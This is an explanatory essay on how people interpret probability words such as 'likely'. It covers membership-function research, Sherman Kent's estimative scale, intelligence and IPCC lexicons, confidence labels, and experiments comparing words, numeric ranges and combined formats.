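Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, show how to obtain such a curve. Twenty graduate students each saw a phrase on a screen above a red and yellow spinner, and moved an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase described the chance of landing on yellow. For "likely", yellow covered from 50% to 95% of the spinner, in six steps, but the students never saw a number. In another part of the experiment, they saw two spinners at a time and showed which one the phrase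 described better, and by how much. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the best-fitting probability scored 1.

These curves are easy to mistake for probability distributions. A score of 0.6 at 59% doesn't mean that the speaker has a 59% chance in mind six times out of ten. It means that "likely" is a fair but imperfect description of a 59% chance. Here are two invented listeners:

| Chance of yellow | 50% | 59% | 68% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
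|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well "likely" fits, for Ann | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| How well "likely" fits, for Ben | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

Ann thinks a 95% chance deserves a stronger word. For Ben, "likely" fits better the higher the chance is. To get one number from a curve, researchers can average the probabilities, weighting each by its score:

typical value = Σ (probability × score) ÷ Σ score

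This gives 70% for Ann and 84% for Ben. If an advisor says "likely" about a 68% chance, Ann will think the word fits well and Ben will think it overstates the chance.

Of the 40 curves Rapoport and colleagues drew for "probable" and "likely", two for each student, 20 had a single peak and 17 only rose. Wallsten and Budescu (1995) note in *A review of human linguistic probability processing* that some of the rising curves might have turned down if the spinners had gone above 95%. Each student's scores in one session correlated strongly with their scores in the next, at 0.86 on average, so the differences between people weren't just noise.

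Rapoport and colleagues argue that averaging different people's curves is meaningless. Wintle and colleagues nevertheless averaged simplified curves from 809 people to find the ranges that the public associates with seven official phrases. An averaged curve seems useful for choosing a word to use with a large audience, as long as nobody assumes it describes any particular person.

The width of the curves depends on the word. When participants gave the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could stand for, the median range was about 10 points for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible". People also have very different vocabularies. In another experiment that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 20 people came up with 111 phrases for 11 spinners.

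People treat other people's probability words as vaguer than their own. Wallsten and Budescu cite two studies in which recipients of a forecast read it as closer to 50% than the sender intended. Some of this shift may come from how people report numbers, since their answers also drift toward the middle of the scale when no words are involved.

### Why the same word means more in one sentence than in another

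One reason people take the same probability word to mean different things is the base rate, or how common the event is. Wallsten and Budescu describe a study of weather forecasters, who at work could use "chance" only for a 30%, 40% or 50% probability of rain. The forecasters took the word to mean 39% on average when they read about a "chance" that a twisted ankle was a sprain and not a break, but 18% when they read about a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot. Wallsten and Budescu conclude that nobody can fix the meanings of such words by rule.

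The two events differ in severity as well as rarity, so base rates may not explain the whole 21-point drop. In a cleaner comparison, about snow in the North Carolina mountains, people read "probable" as a higher number for December than for October.

This can be reasonable. If "chance" could mean anything from 10% to 50%, someone who knows that severe reactions to flu shots are rare has a good reason to pick the low end. But the advisor has probably already taken that rarity into account. If the advisor's 40% estimate is for a patient with alarming symptoms, a listener who lowers it to 18% has counted the base rate twice.

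The evidence on severity is more confusing. Weber and Hilton found in 1990 that people read the same phrases as higher probabilities when the consequences were worse. But serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, which makes the effect of severity hard to separate from the effect of how common the illness is. In a 1991 study, cancer patients read probability phrases much the same way whether the side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death. Andreadis and colleagues' pooled results show the opposite of Weber and Hilton's. "Common" averaged 43% for severe events and 50% for mild ones, and "rare" averaged 10% and 14%. Each average rests on only three studies, and the difference for "rare" is well within the margin of error.

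Politeness may partly explain the conflict. A doctor who thinks a serious illness is 70% likely might say "possibly" to soften the news. Bonnefon and Villejoubert argued in 2006 that listeners expect this tact, and therefore take a phrase to mean a higher probability when the news is bad. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) describes evidence that speakers do soften their words. In an experiment about a 50% chance that a friend's shares would lose value, people who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to call this "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform were more likely to say "evenly probable".

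When a speaker says "possibly" out of tact, a listener will underestimate the risk unless they take the word to mean a higher probability than it suggests. Dhami and Mandel cite research on pairs of people in which severe events ended up seeming less probable than mild ones. Severity could therefore raise or lower the probability a listener infers, depending on how much the speaker softens the message and how much softening the listener expects. A blunt doctor who says "possibly" and means it literally may frighten a patient who is used to tactful doctors.

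Probability words also have a direction. "There is a chance that the treatment will work" and "It is doubtful whether the treatment will work" could both describe a 30% probability, but the first draws attention to success and the second to failure. *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* (Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten, 2003) builds on the idea that most probability phrases are positive or negative in this way, as well as suggesting a number.

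Whether a probability phrase is positive or negative can affect decisions more than the probability it suggests. In one experiment in Dhami and Mandel's review, people were more willing to recommend a treatment described in positive terms than one described in negative terms, even though they took the positive phrase to mean a lower probability of success. A researcher who asked them only for percentages would have predicted the opposite choice. The phrasing also affects how people judge forecasters. When an improbable event happened, forecasters who had called it "a small chance" lost less credibility than those who had called it "doubtful".

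Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that people place negative expressions further from 50% than their positive counterparts, except for those with the word "chance". In the health studies, "likely" is 22 points above the midpoint and "unlikely" is 32 points below it. By those readings, an operation that is "likely to succeed" would have a 72% chance of success, while one that is "unlikely to fail" would have an 82% chance. People also disagree more about negative words, according to Dhami and Mandel, and in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, readings of "unlikely" fit the official range worst.

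### Why misunderstandings go unnoticed

If a doctor says "likely" to mean 65% and the patient takes it to mean 85%, they will carry on as if they agreed. Wallsten and Budescu call this an "illusion of communication".

In 1988, Brun and Teigen asked doctors to give, for each of 14 probability phrases, a range that would include 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges included less than 65% of those interpretations. Vogel and colleagues cite Brun and Teigen's work for the conclusion that most people don't realize how ambiguous these words are.

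Dhami and Mandel make the stronger claim that people's judgments of whether they have communicated successfully are unrelated to whether they actually have. But the study they cite is about recognizing what someone is doing with a digital message, not about probability words. The doctors' ranges are therefore more relevant evidence, though they show only that people underestimate disagreement in general. Much less research has examined whether a speaker and a listener can tell when the listener has misunderstood a particular "likely".

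### People give words and want numbers

Most people prefer to express their own uncertainty in words, and most prefer to receive other people's in numbers. Researchers call this the preference paradox. In a 1993 survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu report, 65% preferred to use words themselves and 70% preferred to get numbers from others. Only about 35% had both preferences, and almost nobody had the reverse pattern. This implies that another 35% or so wanted numbers both ways and about 30% wanted words both ways.

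Wallsten and Budescu think it is consistent for the 35% to prefer words when speaking and numbers when listening. These people know that their own opinions are vague, and words are the easiest way to show it. They also know that other people choose words differently, so hearing a number gives them a better idea of roughly what the speaker means.

Medicine has the same mismatch. In one survey cited in a review by Andreadis and colleagues, only about 35% of obstetrician-gynecologists routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. Yet in 10 of the 12 groups of patients and other laypeople whose preferences the review covers, a majority wanted numbers, alone or with words.

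More recent research has found that speakers' preference for words or numbers depends on the situation. Dhami and Mandel report that people tend to use words when their uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and numbers when it comes from variation in the outcomes themselves. Doctors also prefer words less strongly when a drug's side effects are more severe.

### The case for words

Words can convey things that a single number leaves out. "70%" might come from ten thousand patient records or from a hunch, while "there's a good chance" at least sounds like an opinion. Wallsten and Budescu argue that "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions", so speakers should be free to stay vague until somebody has to decide. A numerical range such as 60–80% also shows how imprecise an estimate is, but it can't convey the finer shades of meaning that a phrase can.

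The direction of a probability phrase can be useful too. "It's doubtful whether the treatment will work" suggests that the speaker has reasons against the treatment and would probably advise looking elsewhere. Dhami and Mandel report that people find implied recommendations clearer in words than in numbers. A patient who trusts the doctor may want such a recommendation. But a speaker can also use direction to steer a decision without saying anything false, and Dhami and Mandel worry that listeners can end up manipulated as well as less informed.

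Using words instead of numbers doesn't seem to make people reason much worse about probability, at least when they choose the words themselves. Wallsten and Budescu report that verbal and numerical judgments were about equally good in an experiment where participants revised probabilities as new evidence came in. When people rated their confidence in factual statements, they were somewhat more overconfident when they used words, though this may be partly because they more often chose 50% when they had to give numbers.

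People tend to average two numerical forecasts but count two verbal ones, so hearing "likely" from two advisors can leave a listener thinking "very likely". Dhami and Mandel treat this as a drawback of words. But counting is a mistake mainly when the advisors rely on the same evidence, and the word "likely" doesn't show whether they do.

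## How have intelligence agencies tried to fix the meaning of these words?

Intelligence analysts mostly use words to say how likely something is, and officials may go to war based on their reports. When the words have caused trouble, agencies have usually responded with a probability lexicon, an official list that ties each word to a range of numbers. The idea goes back to a misunderstanding about Yugoslavia.

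### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote in an estimate that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. As Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he answered that his own odds were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

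Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 at the lowest to 80 to 20 at the highest, so there was no single intended probability for the State Department to misread. A reader who took the phrase to mean 25% would have been 40 points below Kent but close to one of his colleagues. Kent and another board member, Max Foster, found this disagreement more disturbing than the misreading. It was their office's 29th estimate, and they wondered how many of the earlier ones had also been agreements on wording but not on meaning.

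They started with the word "possible". Kent wrote that it is possible for a three-legged horse to win a race, but everyone at the racetrack can see that the odds against it are overwhelming. Intelligence analysts often can't estimate the odds, and Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for those cases, to mean only that something is neither certain nor impossible. His first rule was therefore that nobody should modify the word. "Serious possibility" breaks this rule because "serious" hints at the odds.

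For judgments where analysts could give odds, Kent and Foster drew up a scale. Their first version began with 11 phrases and attached a number to each. They gave it up because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions, and readers would have missed them anyway. The second version began with the numbers and had five steps:

| Kent's term | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
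| almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| probable | 75% | 12 points |
| chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The scale has no term for a 15% chance, and Kent didn't follow it exactly. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", but told readers it meant about one chance in four. He also noticed that a 30% chance of something important is well worth reporting, but calling it "improbable" makes it sound like something to forget about.

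### The poets

A few copies of the chart went up on office walls, but Kent never got it printed in every estimate. He called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and admitted that "poets" was not a compliment. The poets thought a writer on such uncertain subjects could communicate only a general idea. One of them accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". They also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for cases where the evidence couldn't support even "probably". Kent thought this was fudging, because such phrases suggest odds without committing the writer to any.

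The poets argued that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that these readers would miss a word's exact meaning however carefully a mathematician chose it. This was the one argument of theirs that Kent couldn't answer. He wrote, "I realize the truth in the above; I am not reconciled; I deplore it."

In practice, analysts also could not write a whole estimate with only five phrases, so they used synonyms. "We believe" came to mean the same as "probable", apparently because General Smith, who had set up the office, liked to use it and junior analysts would not correct him. Combining synonyms could also cause confusion. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, a very literal reader of "we believe it likely" would multiply them and get 56%. Other specialists had their own scales. Photo interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable",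 and "probable" for what he called "almost certain".

### What analysts and policy officers thought the words meant

Kent's essay appeared alongside a survey by a colleague, David Wark. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. They gave each expression a probability in steps of 10 points, or marked that no number was suitable. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers were within 10 points of the most common one. Of the 41 expressions that he tested without any context, 16 passed. Here are six of the 41:

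| Expression | Most common answer, analysts | Most common answer, policy officers | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certainly | 90% | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| highly likely | 90% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| probably | 75% | 70% | 90% | 86% |
| unlikely | 20% | 20% | 80% | 79% |
| possibly | 50% | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| serious possibility | 60% | 70% | 49% | 55% |

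Wark also found no consensus on "might", "could" or "we believe". The figures for "possibly" are hard to interpret because Wark recorded a range as its midpoint. Someone who agreed with Kent that the word covers everything from 10% to 90% was therefore recorded as answering 50%.

Wark reported that policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than analysts. The two groups' most common answers differed by 5 or 10 percentage points for words such as "probably", "highly likely" and "undoubtedly", and were the same for many others. Policy officers gave a higher probability for "serious possibility", though the analysts' answers had two peaks, so their 60% doesn't mean much. A difference of this size between the two groups can't explain what happened in 1951, and the disagreement within each group was much larger.

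Critics of such definitions said that context always changes what a word means, and that fixed meanings would stop the language from adapting. Wark replied that a range leaves some room for context, and that the agencies could change the ranges when usage changed. To test the effect of context, he put some expressions into sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names changed. The most common answers stayed within 10 points, but each expression appeared in only one or two sentences, and respondents may have known something about the subjects.

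Only one of the 303 people who returned the questionnaire refused to put a number on any of the expressions, but Wark suspected that many people who disliked numerical definitions had not returned it.

### An agency tries percentages

An agency can also print numbers instead of words whose meanings people disagree about. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried this in January 1976. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, had complained about vague language, and Lt. Gen. Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, thought that analysts should be able to give percentages if weather forecasters could. In selected reports, analysts added a percentage to show how likely a judgment was to be right and a letter, from A for high to C for low, to show how confident they were in their sources.

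The agency then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most favored the percentages, which they said gave them more confidence in the information, but few liked the letters. In July 1976, the agency dropped the letters and began giving percentages for all major judgments in one of its main series of reports.

This survey asked for readers' opinions and didn't test whether they understood the reports better. Only about one reader in six answered it. The extra confidence is also a little worrying, since printing "60%" beside a judgment doesn't make the judgment more reliable.

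Several analysts themselves warned that a percentage could suggest more precision than an analyst's "hunch" deserved. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the reports, recalled that the percentages "did not always work well", and blamed poor training and the failure to track the judgments' accuracy. Such tracking is one of the best reasons to use numbers, because it shows whether analysts are calibrated.

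The agency kept using percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for another two years in some form. Marchio found no definitive explanation for why it stopped, but thinks the loss of powerful supporters was one of the main reasons. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. There was also little demand from elsewhere. None of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a study published in April 1977 mentioned the experiment as an example to follow.

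### The American and British scales

The debate revived after American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2011, the National Research Council recommended that analysts attach numerical probabilities to their forecasts whenever possible. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, instead chose words with official probability ranges. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, lists these words in two rows of seven. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, which the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

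| US, first row | US, second row | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
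| likely | probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix terms from the two rows. If a report calls one event "likely" and another "probable", a careful reader may well look for a difference that the analyst didn't intend. Reports that mix the rows must include a disclaimer that the terms mean the same thing.

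The bands have not changed since 2015. ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards* gives June 2023 as the date of the latest revision and approval, but the amendments listed in the directive cover annual training and the ombuds who handles complaints about biased analysis.

The two countries' scales differ most around the middle. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale has no term for an exactly even chance, because "realistic possibility" stops just below 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%. Kent would have objected to putting an adjective in front of "possibility", and people in Kucharski's online quiz differed more over the meaning of "realistic possibility" than over any other phrase. PHIA chose its terms to fit an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but an average is of little use when readers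 disagree so much about a phrase.

The British scale has gaps between all its bands. Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* (2023) explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. But an analyst who puts the chance at 22% still has to pick a word, and the scale gives no rule for choosing one. The American bands have no gaps, but they share endpoints, so 20% could be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". On both scales, the width of the bands hides differences that could matter. An American official who wants to act only above 70% can't tell from "likely" whether the analyst means 56% or 79%.

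### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts also say how good their basis is for a judgment, which they call analytic confidence and which is different from the likelihood of the event. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives the example of someone who says that a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election. That person might have a rigorous study that shows an even race, or might know nothing about either candidate. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but the confidence should be much higher in the first.

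In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had no real doubt that it was part of a weapons program, but analysts hadn't found the other parts of such a program, so he could offer the judgment only with "low confidence". Bush decided not to strike. Hayden said this was because Bush's policy required an imminent threat, and a low-confidence estimate made that hard to justify. Bush seems to have correctly understood that the program was very probably real but the evidence was too weak to justify an attack.

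Readers can easily mistake "low confidence" for "probably wrong". In an assessment leaked in June 2025, the DIA said that American strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. Fortune reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed it as "preliminary" and "low confidence", while the White House maintained that the strikes had "obliterated" the program. Experts told Fox News that the label is common in first assessments and means that the data are limited. That is a good reason to wait for more data, but it doesn't make the opposite conclusion any more likely. Hegseth may have known this and found the label useful, but anyone who took it to mean that the assessment was false confused confidence with likelihood.

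To prevent this confusion, the standards separate confidence from likelihood. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so "we judge with low confidence that an attack is likely" has to become two sentences. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, the rigor of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. It also has them explain what is still uncertain and, where appropriate, what could raise their confidence.

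The American rule grew out of 2013 guidance, which followed complaints from senior readers. The rule doesn't seem to have solved the problem. A National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released, based on information up to April 2019, describes continuing confusion among both analysts and readers, and lists replacing confidence levels altogether as one option. In experiments reported in *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023), showing people a lexicon improved their reading of the probability terms but not of the confidence levels.

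Even specialists disagree about which combinations make sense. The university paper calls it "nonsensical" to say that one country will almost certainly invade another and then express low confidence in that judgment. But this is very close to what Hayden told Bush. Whether it is nonsense depends on what "confidence" means. Friedman and Zeckhauser separate three meanings:

- how far the judgment rests on evidence about the case and not on prior assumptions
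- how much reasonable people could disagree about it
- how much further investigation might change it

Hayden's statement is fine on the first meaning. A doctor can be nearly certain, without running any tests, that a patient doesn't have a disease simply because the disease is rare. The combination is much harder to defend on the third meaning. An analyst who says 97% can't also think that new evidence is quite likely to lower the estimate to 50%. The chance of that is at most 6%, because the estimate can't rise above 100% in the other cases, and the average of the possible new estimates has to be 97%.

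A single label such as "moderate confidence" can also leave out things a decision-maker needs to know, including how much analysts disagree, why they disagree, and whether they could learn more by waiting. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in the compound at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after a run of successes, while his experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. By the spring of 2011, analysts had also run out of practical ways to learn more, so there was little to gain by waiting.

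### Are fixed lexicons worth having?

The agencies say that their lexicons discipline writers as well as inform readers. According to PHIA, the yardstick makes analysts commit to a clear judgment and stops them from writing that something "might" happen without saying how likely it is. ODNI includes clear wording in its accuracy standard, reasoning that readers should receive the message the analyst intended and that nobody can check a vague forecast afterwards.

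PHIA uses words instead of a figure such as 55% because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and a number would look too precise. The DIA's analysts gave much the same reason in 1976. This is a reasonable objection to a single figure, but a weaker one to a range. If "likely" officially means about 55–75%, then "55–75%" is no more precise than the word.

The National Research Council criticized the use of words without numbers because it leaves analysts unable to communicate clearly or measure their accuracy over time. A former American analyst makes nearly the opposite complaint in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, which argues that seven bands are too many and proposes four. The analyst says broader bands would make forecasts more accurate, but that is partly because a broad forecast is harder to get wrong.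 One of the four bands is "possible", for 30–50%, which is the kind of use Kent wanted to rule out.

The same analyst recalls writing or editing thousands of assessments, of which only "a tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework. Much of the best advice, the analyst says, went out by email or phone, where nobody consulted a scale. This is one person's recollection, but if it is typical, an official who has learned that "likely" means 55–80% will be applying a definition that the analyst giving the advice never had in mind.

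## Do fixed terms, numbers or pictures get the intended probability across?

An agency can define "likely" in a table at the front of a report, repeat the definition beside the word every time, or give only the number. Several research groups have compared these options by showing people the same forecasts in different formats and asking what probability the writers meant.

### The climate panel's words

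The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how 223 people from a university community understood 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. One group got no guide to the terms, and another could open the official translation table at any time. Two more groups read the combined format, with a numerical range beside every term.

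The table helped only slightly. With it, 19% of the ranges people gave were entirely within the official range, compared with 13% without a guide. Printing the official ranges in the sentences helped more. In that combined format, 41% of best estimates were outside the official range, compared with 53% in the two groups without printed ranges.

Adding "very" also made little difference to people's readings without a number next to it. In those first two groups, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". With ranges in the text, the medians were 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". The 17% is still well above the official ceiling of 10% for "very unlikely", even though that ceiling was on the screen.

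The wording of the sentences may have caused some of these errors. To get enough examples of "unlikely", the researchers reworded four sentences, one of which then said that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. A reader who loses track of the double negative might answer 90% despite understanding "very unlikely" correctly. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalyzed the same data in *Never Say "Not"* and found that negative wording made people's judgments worse.

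The advantage of the combined format has held up in larger studies. In a 2012 survey of Americans, whose results Wintle and colleagues summarize, people's best estimates were in the official range 21% of the time with no guide, 19% with the table and 30% with the combined format. A 2014 study then compared the table with the combined format in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of estimates that matched the guidelines:

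| Term | Official range | With the translation table | With the range beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| very unlikely | below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| likely | above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| very likely | above 90% | 19% | 37% |

The averages are 27% and 40%. In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than the panel intended. The combined format also made readings more similar across languages, which is useful for a body that writes for readers worldwide.

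But 40% is a poor result when the answer is in the sentence. The panel's notation may be part of the reason, because "likely (>66%)" doesn't give an upper limit. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's readings were less drawn to the middle when the range was written as "66–100%" than as ">66%". Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that people with different politics and attitudes to the environment also interpret the panel's statements differently. Someone who doubts a forecast may give their own probability when asked for the panel's.

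### The American intelligence lexicon

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence lexicon, whose ranges have two endpoints and hardly overlap. Their 924 participants, mostly from Australia, each read eight statements from intelligence reports in one of four formats: with no guide, with a link to the table of ranges, with each term's range visible by hovering over it, or with the range in brackets after the term.

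When the range was in brackets, 82% of best estimates fell inside it, compared with 59% when people had no guide. The figure was 64% with the link and 65% with the mouse-over feature.

One reason is that many people didn't look. Only 47% of those with the link opened the table, and they opened it for about two of the eight statements. In the mouse-over group, 46% said they had used the feature. Even those who looked agreed with the official ranges much less than the brackets group did. People who chose to look were probably more careful than average, which makes the comparison stronger evidence against the table.

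That leaves 18% of best estimates outside a range that the sentence stated explicitly. Danz and colleagues' participants made errors about as often when they only had to repeat a number, so unsupervised online volunteers may not do much better than 80%.

### Why the measure of agreement matters

Wintle and colleagues' main measure, range overlap, gives people lower scores for being precise. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, object that an analyst who writes "likely" means that the probability is somewhere in the official 55–80% band, and may have a narrower range in mind. A reader who answers 60–75% has understood the term but scores only 60% for overlap.

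Mandel and Irwin instead measured how much of the participant's range is inside the official one:

agreement = width of the part inside the official range ÷ width of the participant's range

The reader who answers 60–75% now scores 100%. Someone who answers 40–90% scores 50% on both measures, because only half of that range is inside the official one. Here are the results for the same experiment:

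| Measure | No guide | Table | Mouse-over | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the two ranges | 32% | 39% | 40% | 66% |
| Share of the reader's range inside the official one | 51% | 60% | 60% | 82% |
| Best estimates inside the official range | 59% | 64% | 65% | 82% |

Brackets win on every measure, so the choice doesn't affect which format to use. It does affect how bad words look on their own. By the first measure, brackets double the agreement, while by the third they raise it by about two-fifths. (The first two rows also differ because Mandel and Irwin dropped answers whose minimum was above the maximum, where Wintle and colleagues had rearranged them.)

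Results from different lexicons are even harder to compare. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 85% agrees with the American intelligence agencies' definition (80–95%) but not with the climate panel's. The much higher agreement in the intelligence experiment therefore doesn't show that its participants were better readers.

None of these measures compares the reader's estimate with the forecaster's. Suppose an analyst thinks an attack has a 57% chance and writes "likely (55–80%)", and the reader takes this to mean 78%. The reader's estimate counts as correct because it falls within the lexicon's range for "likely", but the interpretation gap is 21 points. Two people can both follow the lexicon and still differ by the full width of a range.

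### Can the definitions follow the readers?

Agencies could also change the definitions to match how people already use the words. Ho and colleagues built lexicons this way from survey answers. In their more successful method, people gave the lowest, highest and best probability for each phrase, and the researchers turned these answers into membership functions like the ones Rapoport and colleagues drew. They averaged the curves for each phrase and put the boundary between two neighboring phrases where their average curves crossed. A simpler method used only the best estimates.

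Ho and colleagues built the climate lexicon from Americans' answers, with these results:

| Phrase | Climate panel's range | Range from people's usage |
|---|---|---|
| very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |

They then tested the new lexicons on British and Australian readers of the panel's sentences. Between 40% and 50% of the readers' best estimates matched the new lexicons, depending on the sample and the method, compared with 25% to 27% for the official one. The readers could consult the official table while they answered, so if anything the comparison favored the official lexicon.

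For intelligence, Ho and colleagues built a lexicon from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts and tested it on 27 British analysts. The British analysts' readings agreed with the membership-function version 79% of the time, but with the version built by a simpler method only 58% of the time. Agreement was 53% for the American lexicon and 56% for the British lexicon of the time, although for most phrases the readings were closer to the American definitions than to the British ones. Both groups of analysts were small, and when the researchers removed the most extreme phrases, leaving five, the American lexicon did about as well as theirs.

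Wintle and colleagues asked 809 members of the public about the same American terms, and their interpretations matched the official ranges reasonably well. The case for lexicons based on usage is therefore weaker than it appears from the 79% figure. Such a lexicon will help most when the official definitions are far from ordinary speech, as the climate panel's are.

Widening the range each word covers can also raise the agreement rate, but it makes the words less useful. A lexicon with a single word for everything from 0% to 100% would get perfect agreement. The new climate lexicon is far more precise than that, but it still lets a writer call a 42% chance "likely" and gives 76% and 99% the same label. Averaging many people's answers also tends to pull the results away from both ends of the scale, so a lexicon built from averages may have no good word for a 2% risk. Wintle and colleagues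 suggest reserving some words for these extremes, even if people don't naturally use them that way.

### Does the number need a word beside it?

If people agree better when they see a word's numeric range, the word itself may add nothing. Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment that tested this with 1,202 people and NATO's lexicon of probability terms. Participants read about 1,000 displaced civilians and an analyst's forecast, either that half of them would survive or that half would die. The analyst called this outcome "likely", "likely" with the range 60–90%, or a 60–90% chance. Other participants saw the same three formats for "unlikely", which NATO defines as 10–40%.

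| Measure | Word only | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates inside the official range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Share of the reader's range inside the official one | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Average distance from the middle of the official range | 21 points | 14 points | 15 points |

The small differences between the last two columns could easily be chance. Readers understood the intended probability much less well without the range, but removing the word did no detectable harm.

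Words alone conveyed the intended probability poorly. The median reading was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though everyone had seen NATO's list of terms a moment earlier. Nearly a quarter of the word-only group answered exactly 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw both the word and the range and 3% of those who saw only the range. About one in nine put their best, lowest and highest estimates all at or very near 50%, so they may not have known how to turn the word into a number.

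The wording may have made this worse, because a hurried participant could have reported the "half" in "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive" as the probability. But the word-only group still did worse after the researchers excluded everyone who had answered about 50%, so this misreading can't be the whole explanation.

In medicine, adding a word to a number can make patients overestimate a risk more. In 2016, Knapp, Gardner and Woolf gave one group the side effects of a cancer treatment as a word with a number, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and gave another group only the number. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that also read the word did so by much more. "Common" probably suggests something well above one in ten to most patients. In the NATO experiment, the word and the range matched better, so the word was less likely to distort readers' estimates.

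Readers of combined formats could also reasonably mistake a term's definition for the writer's own estimate. In Mandel and Irwin's example, an analyst writes that an attack next week is "likely (55–80%)", where the range only defines "likely". If the analyst actually thinks the chance is between 75% and 85%, no single term fits, and the printed range misleads readers about both the probability and its precision. The analyst could instead drop the word and write "75–85%".

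Budescu and colleagues offer a compromise that keeps the word. The lexicon would supply a default range, which the writer could narrow for a particular claim. One climate finding could then be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". This seems better than a fixed range, though the word then adds very little information about the probability.

### Doing arithmetic with words

People often have to combine several forecasts, which can enlarge a misreading. Suppose a plan works only if two independent steps both succeed. An advisor thinks each step has a 70% chance and calls both "likely". By the advisor's estimates, the plan has a 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, chance of working. A listener who takes "likely" to mean 60% gets 36%, and one who takes it to mean 80% gets 64%. Misreading each step by 10 points therefore produces an error of 13 to 15 points for the plan, and the two listeners disagree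 about whether it will probably succeed.

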